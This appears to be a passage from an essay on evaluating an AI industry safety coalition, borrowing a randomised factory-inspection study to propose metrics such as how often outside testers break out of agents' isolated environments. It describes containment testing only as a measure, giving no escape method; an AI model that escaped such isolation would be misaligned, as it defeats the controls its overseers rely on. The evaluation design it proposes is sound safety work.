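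Reports can also rise because a coalition is working, as they did at OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Boudreau planned for this by giving most weight to what her inspectors saw on the factory floor, less to the clinics' visitor logs and least to the official injury registers. Recorded injuries rose by about 25% in the factories with stronger committees. The rise was not statistically significant, but it came from minor injuries, while major ones fell slightly, as one would expect if workers had become more willing to report.

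An AI coalition could rank its evidence in the same way. The best measure would be how often outside testers break out of a lab's isolated environment, followed by records of blocked network connections and then incident reports. If testers broke out less often while reports increased, the scheme would probably be working.

The Alliance could also copy Boudreau's experiment. SAFE's staff could not review every member at once, so they could choose half at random, help those companies isolate their agents better first, and have outsiders test both groups after six months. The companies that waited would lose little, because some would have to wait anyway, but they might pick up the advice from other members, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

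Such a trial would be cheap and would produce better evidence on AI coalitions than any now available. But the evidence would mostly be about banks, software firms and security companies that use agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not be in either group unless they joined, and there are too few labs like them to randomise.
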